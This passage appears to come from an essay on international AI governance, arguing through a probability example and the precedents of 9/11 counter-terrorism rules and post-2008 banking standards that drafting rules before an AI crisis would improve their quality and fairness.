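Suppose there is a 60% chance that the first serious crisis is recoverable, and a 50% chance that governments would then agree on effective rules. Effective rules would follow in 30% of cases. If draft treaties and trained teams raised the 50% to 70%, that share would rise to 42%. Preparation is worthwhile in this example, but it does nothing about the 40% of cases in which the crisis is not recoverable. Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach second-best and would prefer governments to agree before a crisis.

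A crisis can also produce bad rules. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council ordered every state to make financing terrorism a serious crime, but it did not define terrorism. Some governments then passed broad laws and used them against political opponents. In an AI crisis, the Council might similarly order states to stop "dangerous AI research" and leave each government to decide what that meant.

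Less powerful countries may have little say in such rules. After the 2008 financial crisis, the richest economies wrote most of the new banking standards, although poorer countries had suffered too. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that states left out of the negotiations had the results imposed on them. Drafting the rules in advance would give these countries time to take part. It would also let negotiators add protections that are easy to forget in an emergency, such as a precise definition of what is forbidden, a right of appeal and a date on which the emergency powers end.
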